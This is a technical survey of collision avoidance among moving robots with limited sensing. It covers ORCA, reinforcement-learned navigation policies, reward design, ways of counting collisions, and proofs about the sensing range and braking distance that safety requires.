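# Learned collision avoidance among moving agents with limited sensing

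## Moving to a goal while seeing only what is nearby

Collision avoidance among moving agents means getting several robots, drones, vehicles or people to separate destinations through a shared space without touching. It comes up in warehouses, drone swarms and road traffic, and on pavements with delivery robots. A central computer can plan every path, but in some cases there is no such computer and each agent detects only what lies within a few metres. Engineers first handled these cases with geometric rules, and since about 2017 many have trained neural networks to do so.

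For example, ten disc-shaped robots might share a room ten metres square. Each robot has a radius of 0.3 m and a top speed of 1 m/s. It starts beside one wall and has to reach a mark beside the opposite wall, so most of the straight routes cross near the middle. The robots send no messages, and each has a laser scanner with a range of 4 m.

An agent is anything that moves by its own decisions. The ten robots are agents, and so is a cleaner who walks in with a trolley. The sensing radius R is the distance within which an agent detects other agents and obstacles. In this room, R is 4 m. A neighbour is another agent or an obstacle inside the sensing radius. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to its next movement. It can be a formula, but in recent work it is usually a neural network.

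In decentralised execution, each agent chooses its own action from its own observations. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) specifies that no module computes actions for several agents at once and no agent passes on its goal or planned path. These restrictions apply only during execution. In training, Nakao and colleagues use a second network that sees every agent's goal and scores the agents' choices, but they leave it out when the agents run. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise trained one policy on the pooled experience of all their robots and then gave each robot its own copy.

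Centralised planners can guarantee safety and come close to the best possible set of paths, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and robots give up these advantages when they plan without a central computer. But centralised computation becomes prohibitive as robots are added, every robot needs a reliable and synchronised link to the server, and a fault in the server or the link can disable the whole group. A central planner is also of little use in an unmapped building with human co-workers, because it cannot direct their movements.

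Avoiding collisions depends on how an agent moves as well as what it detects. In the single integrator model, the agent sets its velocity directly, so it can stop or reverse instantly. In the double integrator model, it sets only its acceleration, so its velocity changes gradually. A double integrator needs room to brake, so its safety depends on how far it can sense. Real robots have further restrictions. For example, a robot with two driven wheels cannot slide sideways.

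### What an agent cannot observe

In *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2019) divide each agent's state into a part that other agents can observe (its position, velocity and radius) and a part they cannot (its goal, its preferred speed and the direction it faces). A laser scanner gives good estimates of the observable part.

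Suppose a robot in the example room detects another one coming from the left at 1 m/s. If the second robot's mark lies straight ahead of it, the two will meet in the middle, but if the mark lies around to the right, the second robot is about to turn off and the first can carry on. The first robot observes the same thing in both cases but should act differently, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be right in both. The problem is partially observed because one observation fits many different states of the world. Everett and colleagues therefore have each agent minimise its *expected* time to the goal, averaged over the other agents' possible intentions and behaviour, subject to the constraint that no two discs overlap.

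An agent also cannot detect others beyond its sensing range, so with a range of 4 m the policy receives information about a robot 3.9 m away but not about one 4.1 m away. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, prove that as long as no agents have collided, an agent's set of neighbours can change only at a distance of exactly R, the sensing range. This is because positions change continuously, so an agent cannot suddenly appear in the middle of the sensing disc, and because bodies take up space, so only a limited number fit inside the disc without touching. The policy has to handle an input that grows and shrinks as the agent moves, with very little time to react. If two robots in the example room drive straight at each other, they close the gap at 2 m/s. When they first detect each other, their centres are 4 m apart and their edges 3.4 m apart, which leaves 1.7 seconds before they touch.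 A short range also prevents an agent from planning around a jam, since it cannot detect the jam until it is nearly in it, a limitation Fan and colleagues note in their own robots.

"Limited sensing" means different things in different papers, which affects what their results show. In Nakao and colleagues' work, each agent has the current position and velocity of every other agent at any distance, and lacks only the others' goals and intentions. Fan and colleagues feed their policy the last three raw laser scans, each with 512 distances, and forbid reversing because the scans cover only the half-plane in front. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, restrict each robot to eight numbers, four about itself and its goal and four about its nearest neighbour, and partly compensate by letting robots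 exchange learned messages. Zhang and colleagues set R to ten times the agent's radius, compared with about thirteen times in the example room.

### Safety, liveness and getting stuck

Safety means that no collision ever occurs. If the agents are discs of radius r, their centres must always stay more than 2r from each other and more than r from every obstacle. Liveness means that every agent eventually reaches its goal. Zhang and colleagues require both, because agents could satisfy safety alone by never leaving their starting places.

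An agent can fail at liveness on its own by freezing, which means it stops or dithers because every way forward looks unsafe to it. The usual cause is a planner that first predicts where everyone else will go and then looks for a path through the remaining space. Everett and colleagues explain that in a crowd, the predicted paths can cover most of the floor, leaving no way through. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise predictions do not solve this. In his account, a workable path typically exists because people make room for one another as they walk. A planner that predicts each person separately cannot represent the gap that will open when the robot moves.

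In a deadlock, two or more agents block one another so that none makes progress. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that two deadlocked robots come to rest on one line with both their goals. They are exactly the required safety distance apart, since they could still move if they were further apart and would break the safety rule if they were closer. Such states form a set of measure zero, so a state picked at random would almost never be one of them, but robots do not arrive at states at random. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that a symmetric arrangement of starts and goals necessarily leads to deadlock, and that giving the robots different controller settings is not enough to prevent it. The number of possible blocked arrangements also grows combinatorially with the number of robots. One of the field's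 favourite tests, in which robots swap places across a room, is about as symmetric as an arrangement can be.

### ORCA, the classical baseline

Learned policies are usually compared with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published in 2011. ORCA builds on the velocity obstacle, which *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) traces to Fiorini and Shiller. A velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would lead to a collision. An agent that picks a velocity outside the set is safe as long as the other agent keeps its course. But if both agents react at once, they both swerve, find the way clear and swerve back, so they oscillate. Van den Berg's remedy was reciprocity, the assumption that each agent does its share of the avoiding.

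ORCA applies that assumption at every time step. For robots A and B:

1. Robot A takes B's position relative to its own, p, the sum of the two radii, s, and its own velocity relative to B's, v = v_A − v_B.
2. It forms the velocity obstacle for a time horizon τ: every relative velocity that would bring the centres within s of each other at some moment in the next τ seconds. Drawn on paper, this is a cone that points along p, with its tip rounded off. The rounding leaves out slow approaches that would cause a collision only after the horizon.
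3. If v lies inside the cone, A finds u, the smallest change that moves v to the cone's edge.
4. A takes responsibility for half of it. It accepts only velocities that differ from its present one by at least u/2 in the direction of u. B does the same with the signs reversed.
5. A repeats this for every neighbour. Each neighbour rules out half of the plane of possible velocities, and from what remains A picks the velocity closest to the one it would like, which is normally full speed towards its goal.

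The agents can do this without exchanging messages, as long as they observe the same positions, velocities and sizes and run the same rule.

Suppose A and B are 4 m apart, centre to centre, and approach head-on at 1 m/s each, with a horizon of 4 s. The relative speed is 2 m/s and s is 0.6 m. The sine of the angle between the cone's edge and its axis is 0.6/4, or 0.15. The relative velocity lies exactly on the axis, so its distance from the edge is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 m/s, which is the size of u. Each robot makes half of this change, 0.15 m/s, nearly all sideways.

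*Forecast-Driven MPC for Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance* (Hailu, Gebregziabher and Raj, 2025) ranks threats using two formulas, one for the time until two robots are closest and one for the gap between them at that moment. If both robots hold their new velocities, the time is p·v/|v|², and moving each robot forward by that time gives the gap. The table applies these formulas to four cases. Its third column assumes that the robots can pass through one another.

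| What the robots do | Sideways change in relative velocity | Distance between centres at closest approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reacts | none | 0 m | contact after 1.70 s |
| Each takes its half, to opposite sides | 0.30 m/s | 0.60 m | they just pass, after 2.0 s |
| Only A takes its half | 0.15 m/s | 0.30 m | contact after 1.75 s |
| Each takes its half, towards the same wall | none | 0 m | contact after 1.74 s |

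When both robots comply, their edges pass with no gap, because ORCA computes the smallest change that avoids a collision. A rounding error can therefore make them collide. Everett and colleagues found collisions in more than half of their simulated runs with ten ORCA agents, until they inflated every radius by 5%. In the head-on encounter, that inflation would leave a gap of 3 cm. It also caused more agents to get stuck, but the team judged this better than colliding in most applications.

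If B does nothing, the pair is still on a collision course after the step, and A has gained a twentieth of a second. At the next step, A still needs to change its velocity by 0.15 m/s. It makes half of that change, then half of the remainder, while the gap shrinks and the cone widens. With frequent updates and enough distance, A may get clear. But ORCA no longer guarantees this, because its guarantee requires both robots to do their share of the avoiding, and a cleaner looking at her phone does not do hers. Later researchers have tried to relax this assumption. Shen and colleagues describe methods that estimate from a neighbour's behaviour how much of the avoiding it will do, and adjust the robot's share accordingly.

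The last row of the table shows the symmetry problem for two robots. Both edges of the cone are equally near, so the smallest change could be towards either one. If one robot goes left and the other goes right, they move towards the same wall and stay in front of each other. A shared convention, such as always passing on the left, solves this for two robots. A fixed convention helps much less when ten robots converge on the middle of a room. Nakao and colleagues focus on deadlocks of this sort.

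ORCA can also fail in crowds. Each neighbour rules out a half-plane of velocities, and enough neighbours can rule out every velocity. The algorithm then picks the velocity that violates the constraints least, which is sensible but no longer guarantees that the agents avoid collisions.

ORCA also assumes perfect sensing, which Fan and colleagues regard as one of the main obstacles to using it outside simulation. If A misjudges B's speed, the two compute different values of u, and their half-changes no longer add up to the required change in velocity. ORCA further assumes that a robot can take any velocity. One adaptation to two-wheeled robots doubles each robot's effective radius, which keeps the paths smooth and free of collisions but causes trouble in narrow passages. A robot in the example room, whose body is 0.6 m wide, would need a 1.2 m gap. A later version enlarges the radius only by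 the robot's error in following its commands, and performs better.

These assumptions are all explicit, so we can tell when ORCA should work. Learned policies replace its rule with one fitted to many simulated encounters. They can learn to cooperate in ways that nobody programmed, but their assumptions are much harder to identify.

### Two ways of counting collisions

Published results use two different measures that are easy to confuse. The episode collision rate is the share of test runs in which any collision occurs. Everett and colleagues report this rate over 500 random test cases, along with the percentage of cases in which an agent gets stuck. The agent safety rate, which Zhang and colleagues use, is the share of agents that have no collision during a run. In their example, 15 of 100 agents collide, so the agent safety rate is 85%, but the whole run counts as a failure when calculating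 the episode collision rate.

Neither the agent safety rate nor the episode collision rate determines the other. Suppose 500 runs with ten agents each give an agent safety rate of 98%, so 100 of the 5,000 agents collided. If they collided in pairs, with one pair per run, then 50 runs had a collision and the episode collision rate is 10%. If the collisions instead involved every agent in each of ten runs, the rate is 2%. In general, with n agents per run and a share f of them colliding, the episode collision rate lies between f and nf/2, or up to nf if agents can also hit obstacles. With 100 agents per run, an agent safety rate of 98% is compatible with collisions in anywhere from 2% of runs to all of them. An agent safety rate of 98% in a crowd of hundreds therefore does not show that a policy is safer than one with an episode collision rate of 5% among ten agents, and it may well be less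 safe.

The two papers also end runs differently, which widens the gap. Koirala and Campbell stop an episode at the first collision. Zhang and colleagues do not model the impact, so their agents pass through one another and can collide with others later in the run. If their runs stopped at the first collision, usually only two agents per run could count as unsafe, and the agent safety rate would rise with the same policy.

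A policy that has had no collisions in its tests may still have some risk of them. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a formula for bounding such a risk, known as the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n, provided n is over 30. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

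Zero collisions in 500 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.6%, or one run in 167. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a collision.

Agents in the same run are not independent, because they share a crowd and one bad swerve can set off several collisions. The calculation should therefore use the number of runs. Zhang and colleagues test each trained policy on 32 random layouts, with up to 1,024 agents in each. If such a test produced no collisions, the limit would be 3/32, or about 9% of runs. Dividing by the 32,768 agents instead would give about 0.009%, which is about a thousand times too low. The rule also covers only situations drawn the same way as the tests, so collision-free runs with ten robots that all follow the policy put no limit on the collision rate when a cleaner walks among them.

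### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can rule out collisions from every starting position a theorem covers, if its assumptions about motion, sensing and the neighbours hold. Computer verification checks one trained network against every input in a stated range, but the general problem is NP-complete, so computing time can rise steeply with the size of the network. Statistical methods use past prediction errors to calculate a region that contains a neighbour's next movements with a chosen probability, as long as the neighbours keep behaving as they did when the data were collected. Simulation allows collisions and stuck agents to be counted directly over thousands of runs, but a programmer chose how the neighbours behave. Trials with physical robots include real sensors, motors and delays, usually in far fewer runs. Accidents in public places involve people who never agreed to take part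 in a test, and the reports seldom record how many encounters passed without incident.

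## How learned policies turn nearby observations into motion

Learned policies replace ORCA's geometric formula with a neural network trained on thousands or millions of simulated encounters. The designs from 2016 to 2023 are no longer current, but the policies of 2026 reuse most of their parts.

### Copying a planner

The simplest training method is imitation. Engineers record what a planner does in many situations and adjust a network until its output matches the planner's. Pinxin Long, Wenxi Liu and Jia Pan did this in 2016 with a geometric planner.

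All three later worked with Tingxiang Fan to test the idea. They trained one network by imitation, on about 800,000 samples, and another of the same structure by trial and error. The robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. In groups of four to twelve, 60% to 72% of the robots trained by imitation arrived without a collision, compared with 100% of those trained by trial and error. The team lists three general limits of learning from examples: it takes a lot of data to cover the different kinds of interaction, the planner's own paths may be poor, and the measure of error that training reduces is hard to design well. Koirala and Campbell also note that small errors can build up once a robot strays into situations unlike its examples.

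### Learning the value of an encounter

Reinforcement learning can train a network without a planner to copy. Engineers define a reward, the agent tries actions in simulation, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CADRL, a method that applies this approach to encounters between two agents.

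CADRL's network does not output a movement. It outputs a value, which is higher the sooner the agent is likely to reach its goal. Its input is 15 numbers that describe the agent, its goal and one neighbour. The method has no sensing radius, since it assumes that an agent can measure a neighbour's position, velocity and size at any distance. To choose a movement, the agent

1. averages the neighbour's velocity over the last half second and assumes that the neighbour will keep it for one more second;
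2. takes 35 candidate velocities for itself and works out where both agents would then be;
3. obtains the network's value for each outcome, adds the reward for that step, and picks the velocity with the highest total.

Chen and colleagues first trained the network on 500 ORCA trajectories. It learned to predict how long each situation took to resolve rather than to copy ORCA's moves, so the policy could already find faster paths than ORCA in some encounters. The team then trained two copies against each other for 1,000 rounds. At first, each copy often drove straight for its goal as if the other would give way. The team stopped this by subtracting 0.1 from the value whenever one copy arrived almost on time and the other more than two seconds late.

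With several neighbours, the agent calculates a separate value for each possible velocity with respect to each neighbour, then chooses the velocity whose lowest value is highest. In random layouts with eight agents, CADRL agents took an average of 0.54 s longer than they would have on an unobstructed straight run, compared with 0.96 s longer for ORCA agents.

The method's weak point was its assumption that neighbours hold their velocity for a full second. In an example from Everett and colleagues, the network's values favoured going round one side of another agent, but the straight-line prediction marked that route as a collision. The agent drove straight on instead, which was slower for both. The team could not simply shorten the prediction, because over a very short interval the candidate outcomes hardly differ and numerical noise in the network determines the choice. Training also became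 unstable with more than four agents.

*Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) therefore dropped the prediction. Its network, GA3C-CADRL, assigns a probability to each of 11 combinations of speed and turn, and the agent takes the most probable one. A second output, used only during training, estimates the value of the situation. An action that turns out better than this estimate becomes more probable.

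An untrained network almost never reaches a goal, so it receives almost no reward to learn from. Everett and colleagues therefore had the network imitate CADRL for a few minutes first. They then trained it for about two million rounds, initially with two to four agents and later with up to ten. They report that more than 95% of test runs succeeded with any number of agents up to ten, while an earlier version limited to the nearest three neighbours fell below 80%. In these tests, each agent received the exact positions and velocities of the others.

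### Working straight from laser scans

CADRL and GA3C-CADRL both need separate software that turns sensor readings into a list of agents. Long, Fan and colleagues removed this step in 2018, and Fan and colleagues extended the work. Their network takes in the last three laser scans, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's own velocity, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The simulated scanner has a range of 4 m, so the policy learns under a real sensing limit. The team trained 20 robots in open space and then 58 robots in seven layouts, some with walls. Training took 12 hours on one desktop computer.

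A scan has 512 readings regardless of the number of neighbours, and it shows walls as well as robots. Fan and colleagues argue that tracking software takes computing time and introduces errors. Everett and colleagues prefer a list of agents because a standing person and a rubbish bin look alike in a scan, but only the person may start walking. With a list, engineers can also replace the sensor without retraining the policy.

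Everett and colleagues tested a laser policy of this kind with four robots, and 69% of the runs ended in a collision when the robots' radius was 0.5 m, compared with 8% when it was 0.2 m. The policy was trained on robots of a single size, and its input does not include the robot's own radius, so it cannot adjust for a wider body. The team adds that these results are worse than those the policy's developers published.

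### A reward and its weights

The reward of Fan and colleagues is typical. At each step of 0.1 s, a robot receives

- 15 if it has come within 0.1 m of its goal;
- otherwise 2.5 for each metre by which it has got closer to the goal, or −2.5 for each metre further away;
- −15 if it has hit something;
- a small penalty for turning sharply.

A reward also counts for 1% less with each step of delay, which comes to about 10% per second. Without this discount, a robot would lose nothing by waiting.

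Suppose a robot in the example room is 5 m from its mark and another robot is about to cross its path. It can drive on at 1 m/s or stand still for a second. If nothing goes wrong, the rest of the trip is worth about 19 points, roughly ten for progress and nine for arrival. Waiting reduces that by 10%, or 1.8 points. If the robot drives on and immediately collides, and the collision ends the run, it loses the 19 points and another 15, a total of 34. Driving on therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a collision is below 1.8/34, or 5.3%.

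If the rest of the trip is worth V, the collision penalty is C and waiting reduces the trip's value by a fraction d, the robot does better to drive on when the risk of a collision is below dV/(V + C). If waiting would not make the crossing any safer, the robot does better never to move once the risk exceeds V/(V + C).

| Collision penalty | Risk worth taking to save one second | Risk above which never moving pays better |
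|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.3% | 56% |
| 25 | 4.1% | 43% |
| 150 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1,800 | 0.1% | 1% |

A heavy collision penalty makes the robot more careful but also more likely to freeze. This is a particular problem early in training, when the robot moves almost at random and most attempts to cross a crowd end in a collision. With a penalty of 1,800, the robot would then earn more by standing still than by trying to cross, and it might never learn to cross. *GIANT* (Sejersen, Suzumura and Kayacan, 2026) keeps the rewards for arrival and progress but sets the collision penalty at 25, which by this calculation changes the acceptable risk only slightly. GA3C-CADRL gives a reward of 1 for arrival and −0.25 for a collision, and Everett and colleagues left tuning these values to later work.

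GA3C-CADRL does not reward the robot for progress towards its goal. Such a reward speeds up learning, because the robot gets feedback at every step, but it can also trap the robot. For example, a robot behind a long wall has to move away from its goal to get round the wall, and loses 2.5 points for every metre it moves away. Sejersen and colleagues deal with this by first planning a route on a map, then rewarding progress towards a point that moves along the route.

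### Training together and running apart

Each robot runs its policy alone, but training is usually centralised. In *Learning scalable and efficient communication policies for multi-robot collision avoidance*, Serra-Gómez, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain that when several agents learn at once, each faces neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing, which can make learning unstable. A central trainer can reduce this problem by basing its value estimate partly on information the robots won't have when they run the policy, as Nakao and colleagues do with the agents' goals. Sharing one network among all robots also speeds up training, since 58 robots produce 58 sets of experience at every step.

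However, robots that train only with copies of themselves learn to rely on how those copies behave, which implicitly brings back ORCA's assumption of reciprocity. Fan and colleagues trained their robots only with others that used the same policy. Everett and colleagues also included some agents that stood still and some that ignored everyone else, which makes it harder for a policy to depend on cooperation.

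### When a neighbour comes into range

When a neighbour comes within the distance R, the network's input changes. In a laser scan, one or two readings first drop just below the maximum, and more follow as the neighbour approaches. A robot 0.6 m wide covers about two dozen of the 512 readings at 4 m. The input contains three scans, taken at ten per second, so all three show the neighbour 0.2 s after it first appears.

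A policy that works from a list of agents is harder to design, because the list grows with the number of agents and most networks need an input of fixed length. Engineers have tried several solutions.

| Encoding | What happens when a neighbour crosses R | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots for the nearest few | A placeholder gives way to real numbers, or nothing changes if the slots are full | The network receives nothing about the remaining neighbours |
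| Recurrent network (LSTM), which reads the neighbours one by one into a summary of fixed size | The sequence grows by one | The result depends on the order |
| Average pooling | Each neighbour's weight falls from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) | A close neighbour counts no more than a distant one |
| Attention | The newcomer takes a share of the total weight | The shares shrink as the crowd grows |

With fixed slots, the worst jump may come well inside R. Everett and colleagues simulated six agents swapping places under a policy that took in only the three nearest neighbours. One agent headed towards another that was outside its nearest three, and made an escape manoeuvre once that agent became one of them. GA3C-CADRL feeds the neighbours to an LSTM from furthest to nearest, so a newcomer at the edge of the range should have the least influence on the LSTM's summary.

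Attention gives each neighbour a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In the version Koirala and Campbell use, neighbour j has the weight exp(α_j) / Σ exp(α_k), where α is the score and the sum covers all neighbours. Suppose one neighbour is close and scores 2, and nine are distant and score 0. The close one gets 7.4/(7.4 + 9), or 45% of the weight, whereas averaging would give it 10%. With 49 distant neighbours instead of nine, its share falls to 13%. SARL, DS-RNN and InforMARL, published between 2018 and 2023, are well-known policies that use attention or graph networks. A graph network represents agents as linked points and updates each agent's description using the agents linked to it.

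The encoding may matter less than the training. Everett and colleagues found that in groups of six to ten agents, an LSTM did about as well as a network with room for only four, once both had trained with up to ten agents. Expanding the four-agent network to take six or eight helped little and sometimes hurt. The extra training with larger groups brought a much bigger improvement. Sejersen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a graph network when they sent 15 robots through a doorway in 250 trials. Without the graph network, 4.6% of the robots collided, and with it none did. But the robots with the graph network took longer and got stuck slightly more often (3.3% against 2.2%).

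### A comparison from 2026

GIANT, a policy by Sejersen and colleagues, combines laser scans with a list of agents. Its scanner has a range of 3.5 m and takes 120 readings in a full circle. One part of the network processes the scans. Tracking software picks out moving objects, and an attention-based graph network receives each object's nearest point and estimated velocity. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

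The team compared GIANT with GA3C-CADRL, the 2018 laser policy, which they retrained, and NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for two-wheeled robots that enlarges each robot's radius by its steering error. They tested all four with artificial sensor noise. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals within two minutes without a collision.

| Test | NH-ORCA | Laser policy, retrained | GA3C-CADRL | GIANT |
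|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 20 robots | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Circle, 40 robots | 72.5 | 5 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Doorway, 15 robots | 32.7 | 91.3 | 14.7 | 96.7 |
| Random goals, 40 robots | 97.25 | 95.3 | 83.8 | 99.25 |

GIANT had an advantage over GA3C-CADRL because the tests were larger versions of layouts GIANT had trained on. GA3C-CADRL had never trained in narrow spaces, and because it accepts only discs as input, the team had to represent the walls as rows of discs. GIANT's 95% success rate still means that an average of two robots collided in each 40-robot run, since all the failures were collisions.

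With random goals, NH-ORCA did better than both older learned policies, so a learned policy does not always beat a geometric one. NH-ORCA's results also vary between papers. Fan and colleagues had 20 robots cross a circle of radius 6 m, and 78% of those using NH-ORCA succeeded. All of them succeeded in Sejersen and colleagues' test, which used a radius of 7.5 m. The extra space may explain part of the gap, but a difference this large makes it risky to rank methods across papers.

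### Learning what to communicate

Robots can make up for limited sensing by sending messages. Serra-Gómez and colleagues use a conventional planner to avoid collisions and train a network only to decide when a robot should ask another for its planned path, and which robot to ask. For robots it doesn't ask, the planner uses the last path each one sent, or assumes a constant velocity if the robot has strayed from that path. The method assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors.

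Koirala and Campbell's 2026 policy also learns what to put in the messages. Each robot converts its eight observed numbers into a message and uses attention to combine the messages it receives. The policy learns by imitation, as in 2016, but it imitates a CADRL policy that has access to the state of every agent.

Koirala and Campbell use a newer type of network, trained by flow matching to learn the whole range of good actions instead of their average. If the policy being imitated passes on the left in half of the examples and on the right in the other half, a network trained to minimise its average error learns to go straight ahead. In flow matching, a sequence of the imitated policy's actions is mixed with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the actions. In use, the robot starts with random noise and shifts it in the learned direction over a few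 steps to produce a short plan. It carries out the first action and then revises the plan.

The policy was trained with four robots. In tests with four, 97% of the robots reached their goals and 3% collided; with eight, 92% succeeded and 6% collided. The CADRL policy it learned to imitate had higher success rates, at 100% and 98%. The learned policy relied on messages between robots. Without them, only 31% of the robots in groups of four succeeded, compared with 62% for a plain imitation network that had never used messages. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbour but receives messages from all the others, so these results do not show how well robots could manage with local sensing alone.

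### What learning gains over ORCA and what it loses

Robots usually reach their goals sooner with learned policies than with ORCA, because a learned policy can slow down early or pass behind a neighbour, while ORCA makes the smallest change that works at that moment. Learned policies can also work from raw scans. In Fan and colleagues' circle tests with 20 robots, the learned policy succeeded more often than NH-ORCA (98% against 78%), even though it used only laser scans and NH-ORCA received the true position and velocity of every robot. Turning limits are easy to include, since the engineer only has to remove the movements the robot cannot make. The heavy computation happens during training, after which GA3C-CADRL needs about half a millisecond per decision on an ordinary processor.

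The main drawback of learned policies is that they typically cannot guarantee that agents will avoid collisions or deadlock, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge. They add that any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the other agents, and that these assumptions are especially hard to justify among pedestrians. ORCA has a guarantee, but in their tests with four agents of radius 0.5 m, it still had collisions in 9 of 100 runs, while GA3C-CADRL had collisions in one.

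A network's assumptions are also harder to identify than ORCA's, and a network can fail in situations that look easy. Fan and colleagues saw their robots drive in curves across empty floor and wander around goals they had almost reached. The robots now use a simple conventional controller in open space and a slower, more cautious version of the learned policy close to obstacles. With this combination, all 20 robots crossed the circle in every trial.

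## Proofs about how far an agent must see

Some limits on collision avoidance apply to every policy, whether hand-written or learned. A robot whose sensing radius is too short for its braking distance may detect an obstacle too late to stop, however well it was trained. The proofs derive the sensing radius an agent needs and show which guarantees hold if its sensors reach that far.

### Room for two agents to brake

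Suppose two identical robots drive towards each other along a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Each has radius r, speed v and maximum deceleration a, and takes time δ to process its sensor readings and start braking. They detect each other when their centres are a distance R apart.

1. During the delay, each robot covers vδ.
2. It then brakes to rest. This takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot covers another v²/2a.
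3. Both robots do this, so their centres come closer by 2(vδ + v²/2a).
4. When they stop, their centres must still be at least 2r apart.

The sensing radius must therefore satisfy

R ≥ 2(vδ + v²/2a) + 2r.

For small robots with v = 2 m/s, a = 6 m/s², δ = 0.05 s and r = 0.15 m, each robot travels 0.10 m during the delay and 0.33 m while braking. Together they travel 0.87 m, and their radii add 0.30 m, so R must be at least 1.17 m. At 4 m/s with braking of 3 m/s², the braking distance is eight times as long, because it grows with the square of the speed and doubles when the deceleration is halved. R must then be at least 6.0 m.

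A sensor range of 3 m is therefore too short for any policy that drives at 4 m/s in such a corridor. A slower policy could be safe with this sensor, and solving the inequality for v gives a speed limit of 2.7 m/s. The robots in the example room have a range of 4 m and need only 1.8 m if they brake at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s.

The sensing range R in these proofs must be a distance within which the sensor never misses anything, which may be well below the maximum range on its data sheet. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses this guaranteed detection distance and subtracts the distance the vehicle travels while its computer is processing. The time between scans also adds to the delay, since a neighbour can come within R just after one scan and go unseen until the next.

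A robot with room to swerve can sometimes manage with a shorter sensing range than it would need to brake. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, calculate the range a drone needs to dodge a moving object. Shifting sideways by a distance y at acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds however fast the object approaches, so the range needed to swerve grows in proportion to the speed. If the two robots at 4 m/s had open floor around them and both swerved to their own right at 3 m/s², each would have to shift by 0.15 m, and the formula gives a range of 3.2 m, compared with 6.0 m for braking. The formula includes a margin, so the robots would still pass with a 3 m sensor, though with less than a centimetre to spare. At 2 m/s and 6 m/s², swerving needs 1.4 m and braking only 1.17 m, so slow robots do better to brake.

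Mandaokar and Rinner's drone takes about 75 ms from first detecting an object to commanding a swerve, and another 0.33 s to get out of the way. Each additional metre of detection range therefore lets it avoid objects approaching about 2.5 m/s faster. Faster processing would help much less, because the drone spends most of the response time moving. It dodged a ball in all 39 untethered outdoor manoeuvres.

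### Inevitable collision states

A robot driving along the corridor at 4 m/s with its front edge 2.5 m from the end wall has not yet hit anything, but it will, because it needs 2.67 m to stop. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the name for such situations. A state s is an inevitable collision state if, for every sequence of controls φ the robot could apply, the resulting state φ(s, t) is a collision at some time t. From any other state, at least one sequence of controls avoids collision forever, so a robot that never enters an inevitable collision state never collides.

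Working out which states these are is much harder. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, shows that a robot has to consider its own dynamics, the future movements of everything around it and, in general, an unlimited time ahead. Among fixed obstacles, it only needs to look ahead as far as its stopping time, because once stopped it can stay where it is. Among moving obstacles, a collision may lie beyond any time horizon the programmer chooses.

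Fraichard checked the collision avoidance of four museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair against these requirements, and all five fell short. The guide robots treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair ignored collisions beyond a fixed horizon. Yet all five had operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. As a provocative conjecture, Fraichard suggested that the people had avoided the robots, and that the same robots might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people.

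Researchers are still working on how to compute inevitable collision states, from which a robot can no longer avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a value function whose sign distinguishes these states from safe ones. The boundary depends on the assumed motion model, braking limits, obstacle shapes and disturbances, so a robot with weaker brakes than assumed has a larger set of inevitable collision states than the function indicates.

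### A neighbour that does not brake

The corridor calculation assumes each robot can rely on the other to brake. If the oncoming robot instead keeps its speed v_b, the first robot has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed. Fraichard shows that this takes a distance of (v + v_b)²/2a, compared with v²/2a for a fixed obstacle. If the oncoming robot is faster than the first can reverse, no distance is enough.

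The problem remains in open space. Suppose the cleaner in the example room walks at 1.5 m/s, while the robots reach 1 m/s. If she keeps heading straight for a robot, the distance between them shrinks by at least 0.5 m every second, whatever the robot does. Starting 3.4 m away, she reaches it within 6.8 seconds. A longer sensing radius gives the robot more time, but she still catches it.

Even if she isn't chasing the robot, a robot that knows only her top speed has to allow for her being anywhere within 1.5t metres of her starting point after t seconds. Within ten seconds, that disc covers the whole room, and the robot can no longer find a path that is certain to stay clear forever. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, mention earlier proofs that rule out every collision, but only under conditions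 robots seldom meet, such as a top speed several times that of anything else in the area.

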